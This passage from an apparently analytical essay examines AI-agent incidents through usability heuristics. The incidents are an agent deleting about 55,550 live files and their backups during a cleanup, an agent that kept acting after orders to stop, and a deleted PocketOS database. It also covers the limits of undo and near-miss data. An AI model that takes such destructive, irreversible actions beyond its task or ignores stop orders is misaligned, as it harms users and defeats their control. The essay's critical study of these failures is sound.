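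TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that the developer asked the agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved clearing out an old test environment with 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. The cleanup followed the links and removed about 55,550 files, only around 7,300 of which it was supposed to remove. It also destroyed the stored versions the developer could have used to restore them. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

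These details are consistent with each other and technically plausible, but one anonymous post is not enough to confirm them. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 live files a second. Someone who halted it after 14 seconds, the total in the earlier email example, would still have lost about 6,500 files. The agent's message was honest and prominent, but it came after the files had been deleted.

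The limits of the undo feature are better supported, because Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, a Turkish news report, cites Claude Code's documentation. The built-in undo covers changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not files it deletes, moves or copies by running shell commands. A user who sees the feature work on edited files could easily assume it covers these other changes too.

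The lesson for "user control and freedom" is that an undo feature should make its limits clear. "Visibility of system status" also matters, for the agent as well as the person, because the folder links hid the test environment's connection to live files. Commenters on the post mostly blamed the developer for having no remote backup. A backup would have limited the loss but would not have stopped the agent from deleting the files.

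| Case | Best-supported facts | Known only from the user | Heuristics involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Her screenshots show orders to stop and the commands that followed | The cause of the lost instruction, and how she finally stopped the agent | User control and freedom, possibly recognition rather than recall |
| PocketOS | Railway confirms the deletion order, the broad token, the missing undo and the recovery | The nine seconds, the original task and the effects on customers | Error prevention, consistency, user control and freedom, visibility of status |
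| 48,000 files | Claude Code's undo does not cover deletions by shell command | The deletion itself and all its details | User control and freedom, visibility of status |

### What a case can and cannot establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a system can fail in a particular way, even if someone has claimed it can't. Crane says that when he reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it. Railway could prevent the same failure from happening again without knowing how many other customers were at risk.

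Cases do not show how often a failure occurs, because that requires both a full count of failures and a measure of use. In a later analysis of about 235,000 people, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If everyone in that sample matched the average, they would log 4.7 million hours a week. Comparing three widely reported incidents with that total does not give a failure rate, because the incidents involved three different products and nobody knows how many others went unreported. News coverage is also uneven, since a deleted inbox is more likely to be reported when its owner works on AI safety.

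Even a regulator may lack a full count of crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which devices such as airbags had deployed, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. AI agents have no equivalent of the police report, and users will not report failures they never notice, such as a missing file.

It is harder still to show that a better interface would have prevented a particular accident. Investigators start from a bad outcome and look back for causes, so they see the pilots who misread a mode and crashed but not those who misread it and recovered. Almost any unclear display can then look decisive. A fair estimate of the interface's effect would need a comparison group, which the simulator experiments had.

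Some cases support a stronger conclusion than others because fewer steps separate the fault from the harm. Delayed deletion already worked on Railway's website, so the same delay on the direct route would very probably have let PocketOS restore its database quickly. In Yue's case, a working stop at 6:01 would have saved whatever the agent moved after that. The argument for Asiana 214 needs more assumptions. A different label would have helped only if the pilots had looked at it, understood it and reacted in time, and they had already missed the airspeed itself.

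Records of near misses would help with both problems, because near misses are far more common than accidents. Anthropic describes one from its own offices, in which auto mode blocked an agent from ending processes across about two thousand computing units. It also reports that at Gusto, a customer, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. Some of those actions may have been harmless, so that figure combines prevented damage with false alarms. Railway can now collect a clearer measure by counting how often customers undo a deletion that a program ordered.
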